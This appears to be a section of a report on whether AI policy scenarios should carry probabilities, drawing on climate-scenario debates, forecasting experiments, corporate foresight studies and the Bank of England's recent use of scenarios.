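The usual objection to giving scenarios probabilities is false precision. Nobody has seen AI automate AI research in many similar worlds and counted how often it led to disaster, but a figure such as 15% can look as though it came from such a count. Probabilities may also narrow attention, since officials who hear that one scenario has a 60% chance may prepare for that one and ignore the rest. And when officials ask for the probability of an outcome that depends on what governments do, the answer is partly a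 prediction of their own decisions.

Climate researchers had this dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, had published a set of scenarios for future emissions and declined to call any of them the most likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, where he argued that fighting global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. In his view, politicians should decide which risks are acceptable, but they need experts to tell them the odds, because otherwise people who know less will make up their own.

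Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. The strongest reason for their position is that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. Physicists can estimate how the climate will respond to a given amount of carbon dioxide, but no physical law determines how much coal people will burn in 2080.

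Schneider's worry was justified that same month, when climate modellers who needed a probability range for future warming gave 35 of the panel's scenarios equal weight. Equal weights are still probabilities, and these depended on how many scenarios of each kind the panel had happened to write. If a set contains three scenarios with high emissions and one with low emissions, equal weighting gives high emissions a 75% chance.

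Researchers later disagreed about RCP8.5, the highest-emission pathway in a newer set. Its creators gave it no probability, but many researchers called it "business as usual", which readers could easily take to mean the likely result if governments did nothing more. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading because the pathway required an implausibly large expansion of coal use. Other scientists replied that total emissions so far had followed the pathway closely and that it was still useful for planning to the middle of the century.

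AI scenario sets can also imply probabilities without stating them. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted expected AI abilities in line with the two middle paths, which suggests that those paths are more likely than the others. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep control of the most advanced AI, which counts against its own Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete. Discarding a scenario as implausible is also a judgment about its probability.

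Leaving out probabilities can also hide the fact that a scenario is out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and their stalled path has AI completing 4-hour software tasks in 2030. By the time they published the paper in February 2026, METR had already measured about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress in other abilities could still stall, but the software figure was obsolete, so a reader who gave the four paths equal weight would have given the stalled path too much.

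If training more government staff to test AI systems would be worthwhile in every scenario, the government doesn't need probabilities to decide to do it. Probabilities matter when the best choice differs between scenarios. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. On average it is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance. An official who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% should therefore both support buying it.

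A rough range is therefore often enough and avoids most of the false precision. The AI Futures Project's range of 5% to 20% for its own plan is a good example. When planners' scenarios overlap or leave gaps, giving a range for one well-defined event is safer than giving percentages for the whole set.

### Attaching questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilities by having planners attach a cluster of short-term questions to each scenario. The questions are short-term because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they predict events three to five years ahead, so asking them for the probability of a scenario in 2050 is not much use. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

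One example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Questions for the triumphant scenario included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. If the forecast probabilities for a scenario's questions rise together, planners should take that scenario more seriously, even before any of the events has happened.

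How much a forecast about an early event changes a scenario's probability depends on how much likelier the event is in that scenario than in the others. Suppose planners give a scenario a 20% chance. They think an early event has a 30% chance if the world is heading towards that scenario and a 5% chance if it isn't, so its overall chance is 10%. Forecasters then raise the event's overall chance to 20%. If the planners keep their 30% and 5% estimates, the scenario's chance must rise to 60%. But if the event's chance in that scenario is 55% rather than 30%, the same forecast implies only a 30% chance of the scenario.

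A single question can therefore mislead badly, which is a good reason to use many different ones, as Scoblic and Tetlock recommend. Their two questions about China probably had a low value of information, because the answers surprised few people. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, has put the idea into practice. Its *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how analysts split a broad issue into the forces that drive it, look for measurable signals of each, and write forecasting questions about the signals. They later combine the forecasts into a report, a dashboard or an index. Experts still have to judge how the separate forecasts fit together, and poor judgment at that step makes the final number unreliable.

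Planners could do the same for the OECD's four paths. They might ask whether METR will report by the end of 2027 that a public model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two weeks. To help separate a technical slowdown from a financial or political one, which the four paths don't do, they could also ask whether the largest technology companies will cut spending on data centres and whether any major government will limit the training of new models.

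RAND's own advice on AI gives probabilities a smaller role. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare in the same way for AGI arriving early.

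Governments could match each decision to the evidence that matters for it. They could keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines, adjust help for workers as jobs actually disappear, and base security measures on what AI can do. They should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. The report suggests two triggers for revising scenarios with long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

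This approach still relies on probabilities. No government can prepare for every serious scenario, so officials who choose the "plausible" ones are deciding how unlikely a future must be before they ignore it. The trigger for AI research also needs to define "substantially" so that people can tell when AI has met the trigger.

Triggers can also come too late, which is why Abaluck preferred forecasts. If a country needs two years to secure its power grid against AI-assisted attacks, officials could start when forecasters give the trigger event, say, a 30% chance.

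## Experiments on scenarios, judgment and decisions

Scoblic and Tetlock want planners to use scenarios and probabilities together, but Tetlock had found years earlier that writing scenarios can distort people's probability estimates. Political experts who wrote scenarios gave a set of alternative futures a total probability far above 100%. Other researchers have found benefits, such as slightly more accurate forecasts or a greater willingness to give up a failing strategy. The results depend largely on what people do with the scenarios and on whether researchers measure accuracy, confidence, choices or people's opinions of their own decisions.

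### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Adding detail to a story can make it easier to believe but less likely to come true. Someone might give a 10% chance that a leading AI company will pause its research in 2027, but a 15% chance that an AI system will cause a national power cut that year and a leading AI company will then pause its research. The longer story feels more likely because it supplies a reason for the pause. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Whenever the longer story comes true, the shorter one does too, so the longer one can't be more likely. If the power cut has a 5% chance and would lead to a pause 60% of the time, the chance of both is 3%.

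In the unpacking effect, people give the parts of an event a higher total probability than they give the whole event. For example, a person might give a 10% chance to a pause in AI development for any reason. If a researcher then asks about each possible main cause, the same person might say 5% for a law, 4% for an agreement between companies, 6% for an accident and 3% for anything else, which adds up to 18%. The two answers can't both be right, but the mismatch doesn't show which is better. The person may have forgotten about accidents at first, in which case 18% is probably the better forecast. Or each question may have drawn attention to reasons for a pause and away from how often companies carry on.

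Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, searched for studies of how scenario planning affects biases and found only 16 relevant publications, about half of which included a control group. In one of the 16, Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that students committed the conjunction fallacy, giving a higher probability to an event with several causes than to an event with one. They also assumed that events occur together more often than is mathematically possible.

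Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a recent champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's record for the season.

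Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference, so Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. If Carroll is right, a vivid narrative such as *AI 2027* could make its dates seem more probable even to readers who don't find its arguments convincing. But the experiment compared people who imagined opposite outcomes, so it can't show whether the students who imagined Carter winning became too confident or the others became too doubtful.

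### Experts who wrote their own scenarios

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the alternative outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, they judged every outcome more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

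Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% would not have corrected the distortion. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together, a 20% chance that only Quebec leaves and a 5% chance that the rest of the country splits up too. After writing scenarios, the expert gives these outcomes 70%, 53% and 35%, which total 158%. Dividing each number by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of some kind of break-up is now 56%, up from 25%.

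Surveys can avoid impossible totals by having respondents divide 100% among the alternatives, as Grace and colleagues did in their questions about the long-run effects of machine intelligence. Respondents can still give too much probability to the dramatic futures they have just pictured and too little to an uneventful one.

Tetlock sorts experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more open-minded. Foxes generally forecast better, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. They probably knew enough to think of a believable route to almost any outcome. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed most of the scenarios.

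The experts' forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the impossible totals. Probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens, but the loss of accuracy depends on how events turned out in just two countries. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if the province had left, the experts' higher probabilities would have been more accurate. Crawford lists no control group for these exercises, which lasted about five weeks, so news during that time may have changed some forecasts, though it can't explain why the probabilities stopped adding up to 100%.

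Tetlock found the same error in judgments about the past. When experts judged the ways history might have gone differently one by one, they gave them a higher total probability than they gave the whole set.

Scenario planning doesn't always lead people to imagine unfamiliar futures. In a 2008 study by Ron Bradfield, four groups of five or six students spent a day developing scenarios with a facilitator, who encouraged them to consider extreme outcomes. They resisted, and built their scenarios mostly around events that had recently been in the news. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the exercise changed their thinking. A group that wrote AI scenarios this way might base all of them on the current year's news.

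### Teaching forecasters to use scenarios

A few years after his book, Tetlock helped run a much larger test of scenario training. The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters, was competing in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of others' forecasts, or worked in teams.

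The scenario and probability courses each took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Participants then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

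Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. On a yes-or-no question, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way.

Forecasters trained in probability were more accurate than those trained in scenarios, who were more accurate than those with no training. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two trained groups about one time in 40. The averages below are from the first year, cover questions open for at least a month, and weight the three ways of working equally.

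| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least news to go on, and hardly at all later, while probability training helped throughout. These results are based on raw scores, which, unlike the main comparison, were not adjusted for question difficulty. Forecasters chose their own questions, so some of the differences may come from some groups choosing easier ones.

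The advantage of probability training over scenario training is less certain than the benefit of training in general. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the first year using 384 forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions. Forecasters with scenario training scored 11% better than untrained forecasters, and those with probability training scored 10% better. Leaving out less active forecasters limits the sample to people who took the task seriously, but it also weakens the random assignment, because the courses may have affected who kept going.

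Scenario training helped, even though Tetlock's earlier exercises had made experts less accurate. The training guarded against the errors those experts had made. It taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100%, warned them not to predict too much change, and told them to turn their best and worst cases into a range that they were 95% sure would contain the answer. The experiment therefore supports scenarios combined with lessons in probability, rather than storytelling alone. It doesn't show how much the scenarios themselves contributed, and the project didn't test them separately again because it merged the two courses in the second year.

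### Feeling surer without being more accurate

The experiments on confidence seem to contradict one another. In Schoemaker's 1993 experiments, management students gave ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and the ranges became wider after they used scenarios. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the murder rate in Chicago, up to 50 years ahead. Those who had read short scenarios about social trends were more confident in their forecasts than a control group who read none.

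Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "confidence". Schoemaker inferred it from the width of the ranges people gave, while Kuhn and Sniezek asked people to rate it on a nine-point scale. The two measures can move in opposite directions. According to Crawford, Kuhn and Sniezek's students also gave wider ranges after reading opposing scenarios. A student could therefore think a wider range of murder rates was possible and still feel surer of their best guess, perhaps because the scenarios had given them more reasons for it.

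Scenarios sometimes narrow the ranges people give. Kuhn and Sniezek's students gave narrower ranges after reading a single scenario, and Schoemaker's gave narrower ranges when they had to write scripts for extreme high and low outcomes. Schoemaker thought his students had found their own scripts hard to believe. If so, showing a sceptical official a story that ends in superintelligence could make them surer that nothing like it will happen.

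Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow. If people give 20 ranges and say they are 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the true answer. Widening helps people whose ranges contain only 10 of the answers, but not those whose ranges already contain 18. Researchers can't check this for 50-year forecasts until the 50 years have passed.

A 1987 experiment by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol checked forecasts against outcomes. Students and corporate planners made forecasts up to 11 years ahead, some after reading several scenarios and others without any. Crawford reports that those who had read scenarios were more confident but no more accurate. When they learned the outcomes, they were just as surprised by their errors as the others were, although scenario planners most often promise to prepare people for surprises.

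Scenarios can also shift forecasts in the direction they describe. Kuhn and Sniezek's students forecast higher numbers after reading about a rising trend and lower ones after reading about a falling trend. In a 2002 study by Lisa Sedor, professionals and business students forecast higher earnings for a company when given scenarios about its plans to earn more, especially if it had been losing money. Learning about a company's plans can be a good reason to change a forecast, but these studies don't show whether people changed theirs by the right amount.

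### Different choices

Scenario planners often say they aim to improve decisions rather than forecasts. Some experiments therefore test whether scenarios reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might approve a safety test that "catches 90% of dangerous models" but reject one that "misses 10%", although the two tests are equally good.

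*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which 252 graduate management students showed less framing bias after scenario planning. The students did the exercise in groups over one day, with a facilitator. Crawford adds that the full process reduced the bias more than a shortened version, which may have worked no better than no planning. Less framing bias is an improvement in reasoning, since a change of wording is no reason to change a decision, but people who choose consistently can still choose badly.

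Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and may have rated them too highly after spending a day on them. Two studies of workshops in organisations had comparison groups but also relied on self-reports. Participants described their decision-making as more intuitive and less rational after the workshops, which could be good or bad.

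The way a scenario exercise is introduced can bias its participants. In experiments, Crawford gave volunteers a description of an organisation that made the threats to it sound either high or low. Even small changes in the description affected which driving forces they thought of, how they connected them and how important they judged them to be. The students in the 2013 experiment resisted a misleading description of a choice, but a first briefing may still bias a scenario team.

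In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops at three American transport agencies. Executives, government planners and other specialists with practical knowledge of the decisions judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Before the workshop, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert, largely at random, to one of three or four scenarios. Experts with the same scenario discussed it together and used poker chips to mark the investments that would be useful or wasteful in it, then answered the original questions again. They answered them a third time after hearing about and considering all the scenarios.

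Many experts changed their minds, but their average confidence did not change. By the end, 55% of judgments had changed at a state transport department and 69% at a port, where average confidence was 81% both before and after. Some judgments might have changed anyway, since people who fill in the same questionnaire twice in a week don't always give the same answers, and there was no control group to show how many.

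After working with a single scenario, the experts at the port tended to shift their opinions of investments in the direction it suggested. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in the scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 31% for investments the group had found wasteful. This result is partly circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. Even so, it is a good reason to give officials more than one AI scenario, because with only one they may judge a policy by how well it suits that future.

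In a study by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between four ways to fund each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to pay for specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money without choosing the projects yet. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before a workshop and 50% of the time after considering several scenarios, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The result is less certain than the study's statistics imply, because the significance test treated the 351 answers as independent even though they came from only 27 people. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

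Whether a more flexible choice is better depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a specialised AI testing centre would be worth £10 million to a government if AI progress is rapid and £2 million if it is slow, while an uncommitted fund of the same size would be worth £7 million either way. The centre is the better investment if the chance of rapid progress is above 62.5%, and the fund is better if it is below. An official who switches from the centre to the fund after reading four scenarios has therefore made a better choice only if the chance of rapid progress is below 62.5%.

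Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closer to measuring results. They used a business game with several rounds in which players had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Players who imagined different futures for the industry in a scenario exercise were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. Scenario exercises may likewise do less to persuade governments that have done well by leaving AI companies alone.

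Switching was always the right choice in this game, so the experiment shows that scenarios can help people change course, but not that they help people tell when they should. A player with a stronger urge to switch would do worse in a game that rewarded staying put. A fairer test would randomly assign players to one game or the other without telling them which, and check whether those who had used scenarios switched more often only in the game where switching was right.

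### How far the results carry to AI policy

None of these experiments was about AI, and many of the participants were students, but the effects could be at least as large among AI experts. In Tetlock's exercises, open-minded specialists made the worst mistakes, so AI researchers who write detailed stories about takeovers or treaties may be more likely than students to overestimate the probability of those events.

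Experts with firm opinions may be harder to influence. At the port, the transport experts changed 71% of their judgments after working with one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain about. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a person who is already certain can't become more certain. Still, a one-day workshop may not do much to change the views of the people who run AI policy, because they have often defended a position in public for years.

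Even a short exercise can help. The Good Judgment Project's 45-minute courses improved forecasts over a tournament that lasted about eight months. A bigger problem is that the project's questions were open for only 102 days on average, while AI policy often depends on what will happen in ten or 30 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts' accuracy declined faster over time on topics where their expertise gave them no advantage even in the short run. There is therefore little reason to expect AI experts who can't forecast next year's events better than others to do so for 2050.

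Probability training may also lose some of its advantage over longer periods. In the tournament's fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which principles they had used, and found the best results when people compared an event with similar past events. There are plenty of past elections and missile tests, but no past cases of AI taking over AI research. This is a reasonable argument for using scenarios in AI policy, as Herman Kahn argued for nuclear strategy. But even if probability training is weaker in such cases, it doesn't follow that scenarios work. With no similar cases to correct them, people may also be more easily misled by a vivid story.

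People who make real decisions face consequences that the participants in these studies did not. The transport experts advised on real investments but did not have to answer for the results, and the players in the business game had nothing at stake outside the game. A minister who changes AI policy after a workshop has to persuade colleagues, companies and voters who did not attend it. Phadnis and colleagues also note that firms such as Shell use scenarios continually, which may affect executives differently from a single session.

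The tendency to overestimate the probability of imagined events is probably the finding that applies best to AI scenarios, because it appeared among both students and experts, and in the experts' case over several weeks. Anyone who runs an AI scenario exercise can easily test for it by asking participants for the probability of the whole event before they read or write anything, then asking for the probabilities of both the whole and its parts afterwards. If the probabilities of the parts add up to much more than that of the whole, or the probability of the whole has risen although nobody has learned a new fact, the participants should explain why before anyone uses their numbers.

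## What organisations' use of scenario planning shows

Companies and public bodies have used scenarios for decades, so researchers can look for effects on real decisions that a one-day experiment would miss. But organisations choose whether to use scenarios, and those that do may also be richer, better run or more worried about the future. Any of these differences could affect how well they perform.

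Suppose scenario planning has no effect on profits. Half of all companies are well managed, and 60% of these use scenarios, compared with 20% of the others. Half of the well-managed companies beat their industry's average profit, compared with 20% of the others. Then 42.5% of scenario users will beat the average, but only 30% of non-users will. A researcher who compared users with non-users would find a clear advantage for users, but it would come entirely from better management.

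### Company performance

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that scenario planning was associated with faster growth, higher profits and higher returns on capital. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, the study can't rule out that stronger companies are more likely to take up scenario planning. A profitable company can more easily afford planners and consultants.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, measured planning in 2008 and results in 2015 to try to establish which came first. They asked managers at large European multinationals how well their company noticed, interpreted and acted on outside changes, a practice called corporate foresight. They compared the answers with how much foresight each company needed, given how complex and volatile its business was. They called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its needs, "vulnerable"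 or "in danger" if it did too little, and "neurotic" if it did too much.

In 2015, vigilant companies made up 63% of the top group, which combined the most profitable fifth of each industry, and 24% of the bottom group. The vigilant companies' stock-market value had grown by 75% on average, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Rohrbeck presented the results in Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance* as clear evidence that systematic preparation benefits companies.

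The study's one good answer to the objection that well-run companies are simply better at everything is that the most profitable companies in 2008 were less prepared than the least profitable ones. But this finding suggests another possible explanation for the prepared companies' later success. Companies in trouble tend to change many things at once, and Rohrbeck and Kum cite evidence that firms expecting poor returns spend more on research and development. They did not control for that spending, or for past performance, investment or ownership, so the later success could have come from new products that the companies would have developed anyway.

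Some companies would also have recovered from a bad 2008 whatever they did, and some would have slipped back after a good one. This could partly explain why 40% of vigilant companies rose to a higher performance group, compared with 9% of the rest, but not why vigilant companies ended up ahead.

The sample is also small. Of 467 companies invited, 83 gave usable answers, and the researchers found profits for 70 of them and stock-market values for 42. Companies that had failed or been taken over by 2015 may be among those missing. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any gap of more than 15% as significant without calculating how often chance would produce one. They describe ten vigilant companies in the top group, which implies a group of about 16, so moving three companies into or out of the vigilant category would change the vigilant share of the group by almost 19 percentage points.

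The researchers then looked into the companies that had followed the predicted pattern to see how foresight might have helped them. One was a carmaker that set up a team to scout for future technologies and later led in features such as automated driving and parking. The researchers did not look into companies that had prospered without preparing, which would have been a better test.

Even if foresight did cause the success, the study would provide little evidence about scenarios. None of its 45 questions mentions them, and a company could get the highest score by tracking new technology and sharing what it learned, without writing a scenario.

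### Participants before and after workshops

In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) studied how participants make decisions rather than company profits. The subtitle refers to four companies, but the data come from 170 people in ten American organisations. Before and after a series of scenario workshops, participants used a five-point scale to rate statements about how they make decisions. A comparison group of 44 volunteers answered the same questions twice without attending the workshops.

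| Average score | Workshop group, before | Workshop group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

Changes this large are a reason for suspicion. The questionnaire is supposed to measure habits, but a change in habits can't be observed until participants have gone back to work. The researchers also ran the workshops and wrote the scenarios, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

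The comparison group is of limited help because it differed from the workshop group from the start. It scored much lower on rational decision-making, and 41% of its members had been with their organisation for more than ten years, compared with about 13% of the workshop participants who gave this information. Its avoidance score rose by almost half a point without any workshop, so scores can change for other reasons.

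Bodin and colleagues regard greater intuition as a benefit, since participants may have learned to judge a situation from incomplete information. But the rational scale includes statements about double-checking sources and deciding logically and systematically. If participants did less of this afterwards, many employers would be dissatisfied with the result.

Self-reports do not always improve after a workshop. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, which also lacked random assignment, found no significant change in how agile participants thought their organisation was. Meyerowitz, Lew and Svensson (2018) identified benefits of scenario planning from fifteen case studies with South African executives, but relied on the executives' own perceptions of those benefits.

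### Shell, UPS and the Coast Guard

In the usual story about Shell, its planners described a sudden rise in oil prices before it happened in 1973, managers prepared for it, and the company came through the crisis better than its rivals. A dated copy of the scenarios could show what the planners had described, and board papers could show whether managers changed an investment because of the scenarios. To find out whether the scenarios helped Shell do better, researchers would also need to compare it with similar oil companies that had none.

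Most writers rely instead on Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work at Shell and published his account in *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, 12 years after the crisis. Phadnis and colleagues cite it as their source for Shell's success. Wack was well placed to know what the scenarios contained, but his account is weaker evidence about why other managers acted as they did, and he had an obvious interest in crediting the scenarios.

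In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., which gave it more than 3,500 shops in the United States. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016) says that one of four scenarios UPS managers had considered, "Brave New World", convinced them to invest in shops. That scenario described a deregulated, global market. The article cites no document from the time to support this account, and managers looking back are likely to remember the scenario that fitted what they did and forget the other three. UPS's rival FedEx bought the copy-shop chain Kinko's a few years later, so owning shops may have been clearly attractive without a scenario, though FedEx may just have been following UPS.

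The same article describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The credit union survived because its managers had considered scenarios in which Enron could not support its growth, and had reduced their dependence on it. Careful managers might have done that without scenario planning, and the article calls such stories "anecdotal".

The US Coast Guard ran a scenario project called Long View in the late 1990s and followed it with Project Evergreen, which it has renewed every few years. In *Learning from the Future*, a 2020 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Peter Scoblic credits this work with helping the service adapt. The dated scenarios are good evidence of what officers imagined before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the claim that this changed what they did later depends much more on participants' memories. The attacks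 also brought the Coast Guard new duties and a place in the new Department of Homeland Security, so it would have had to change a great deal even without scenario planning.

Successes like these are bound to turn up if enough organisations write scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using the method by 1981. If each of those roughly 380 companies wrote three scenarios, they produced more than 1,000, and a few would have resembled later events by luck. Failures seldom become famous, and *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) is unusual in comparing a successful exercise with a failed one. But two organisations differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why one exercise succeeded and the other failed.

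### The Bank of England

Every quarter, the Bank of England publishes conditional forecasts of UK inflation and growth for the next three years. The central forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even when the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets those rates, expects to set different ones. It also takes energy prices, exchange rates and government budgets as given.

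Readers therefore had to infer the committee's view of interest rates from its inflation forecast. If the forecast showed inflation below the 2% target in two or three years, the committee probably thought the interest rates that markets expected were too high. An AI forecaster would put readers in a similar position by publishing a date that assumed a law would pass when the forecaster did not expect it to.

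After inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks' forecasts had worsened by a similar amount. The pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine had probably made large errors inevitable.

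Bernanke advised the committee to discuss alternative scenarios regularly and to publish some of them. The committee could use scenarios to compare interest-rate policies, to explore shocks such as a jump in energy prices, or to examine what would happen if it had misunderstood how the economy works. He also wanted the Bank to give the central forecast less prominence and to warn readers clearly when the committee disagreed with its assumptions. One obstacle was the Bank's ageing software and models, which made it hard for staff to produce scenarios.

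The Bank welcomed the advice. According to *BoE: Implementing Bernanke Report Already Underway*, by the consultancy Continuum Economics, its staff began to simulate how interest rates should move in each of several scenarios, and then what would happen if the committee chose the policy for one scenario and another came true. The second step tests a decision as well as describing a risk. By February 2026 the Bank was publishing scenarios alongside its central projection.

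In January 2026 it also published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, which shows one way to check a conditional forecast after its condition has failed. The committee member Alan Taylor explains in a June 2026 speech, *Central reservations*, that staff took the forecast from August 2021, replaced its assumptions about energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and government budgets with what had actually happened, and ran the new figures through the same models. The corrected assumptions, together with other global factors, accounted for much of the error at inflation's peak in late 2022. The old models did not produce all of this explanation, because part of it relies on an estimate staff made afterwards of how much more than usual global prices had mattered.

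A good result on this test does little to help a household that relied on the forecast, because it had to pay the higher prices whichever assumption was wrong. The Bank's conditions also sometimes did harm when there was no great shock. Taylor argues that markets' expected path for interest rates has been a poor guide to actual rates for 20 years, and that relying on it helped push the inflation forecasts too high between February 2025 and February 2026.

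In April 2026, after another jump in energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. The scenarios combined different energy prices with different "second-round effects", which occur when higher energy costs lead workers and companies to raise wages and other prices. In the grid below, A, B and C are the published scenarios. Taylor's speech adds T, the forecast the Bank would traditionally have made, and M, which comes from a colleague's speech.

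| Energy prices | Smallest second-round effects | Usual assumption | Stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path markets expect | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise sharply | | | C |

The published scenarios change two things at once, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between A and C comes from energy and how much from wages. The traditional forecast would have been between A and B, though readers may assume that the middle scenario is the most likely. Based on the prices of financial options, staff estimated about a 5% chance that energy prices would be higher than in C. Taylor would like the Bank to give the public more guidance of this kind.

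Taylor thinks scenarios should accompany a central forecast, not replace it. Every scenario departs from some baseline, so an error in the baseline affects all of them, and if the Bank of England gives no central view, others will supply their own. This is a strong argument. Climate modellers supplied their own view in 2001, when they gave equal weight to scenarios that had come without probabilities. Some former members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee are more enthusiastic about scenarios, and say in Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* that the approach suits very uncertain times.

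Neither view is an evaluation of the decisions. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, but this finding doesn't show whether using scenarios helped. The Bank has also been rebuilding its models and changing how the committee works, so even if its interest-rate decisions improved, it would be hard to say how much scenarios contributed.

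### The newest reviews

In May 2026, *California Management Review* published *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue on scenario planning. The introduction refers to the method's "proven advantages" and cites two works in support. One is Schoemaker's 1993 paper, whose experiments used students. Schoemaker is also one of the introduction's six authors. Another is Phadnis, who in 2014 had called evidence of the method's effect on managers' thinking "almost nonexistent".

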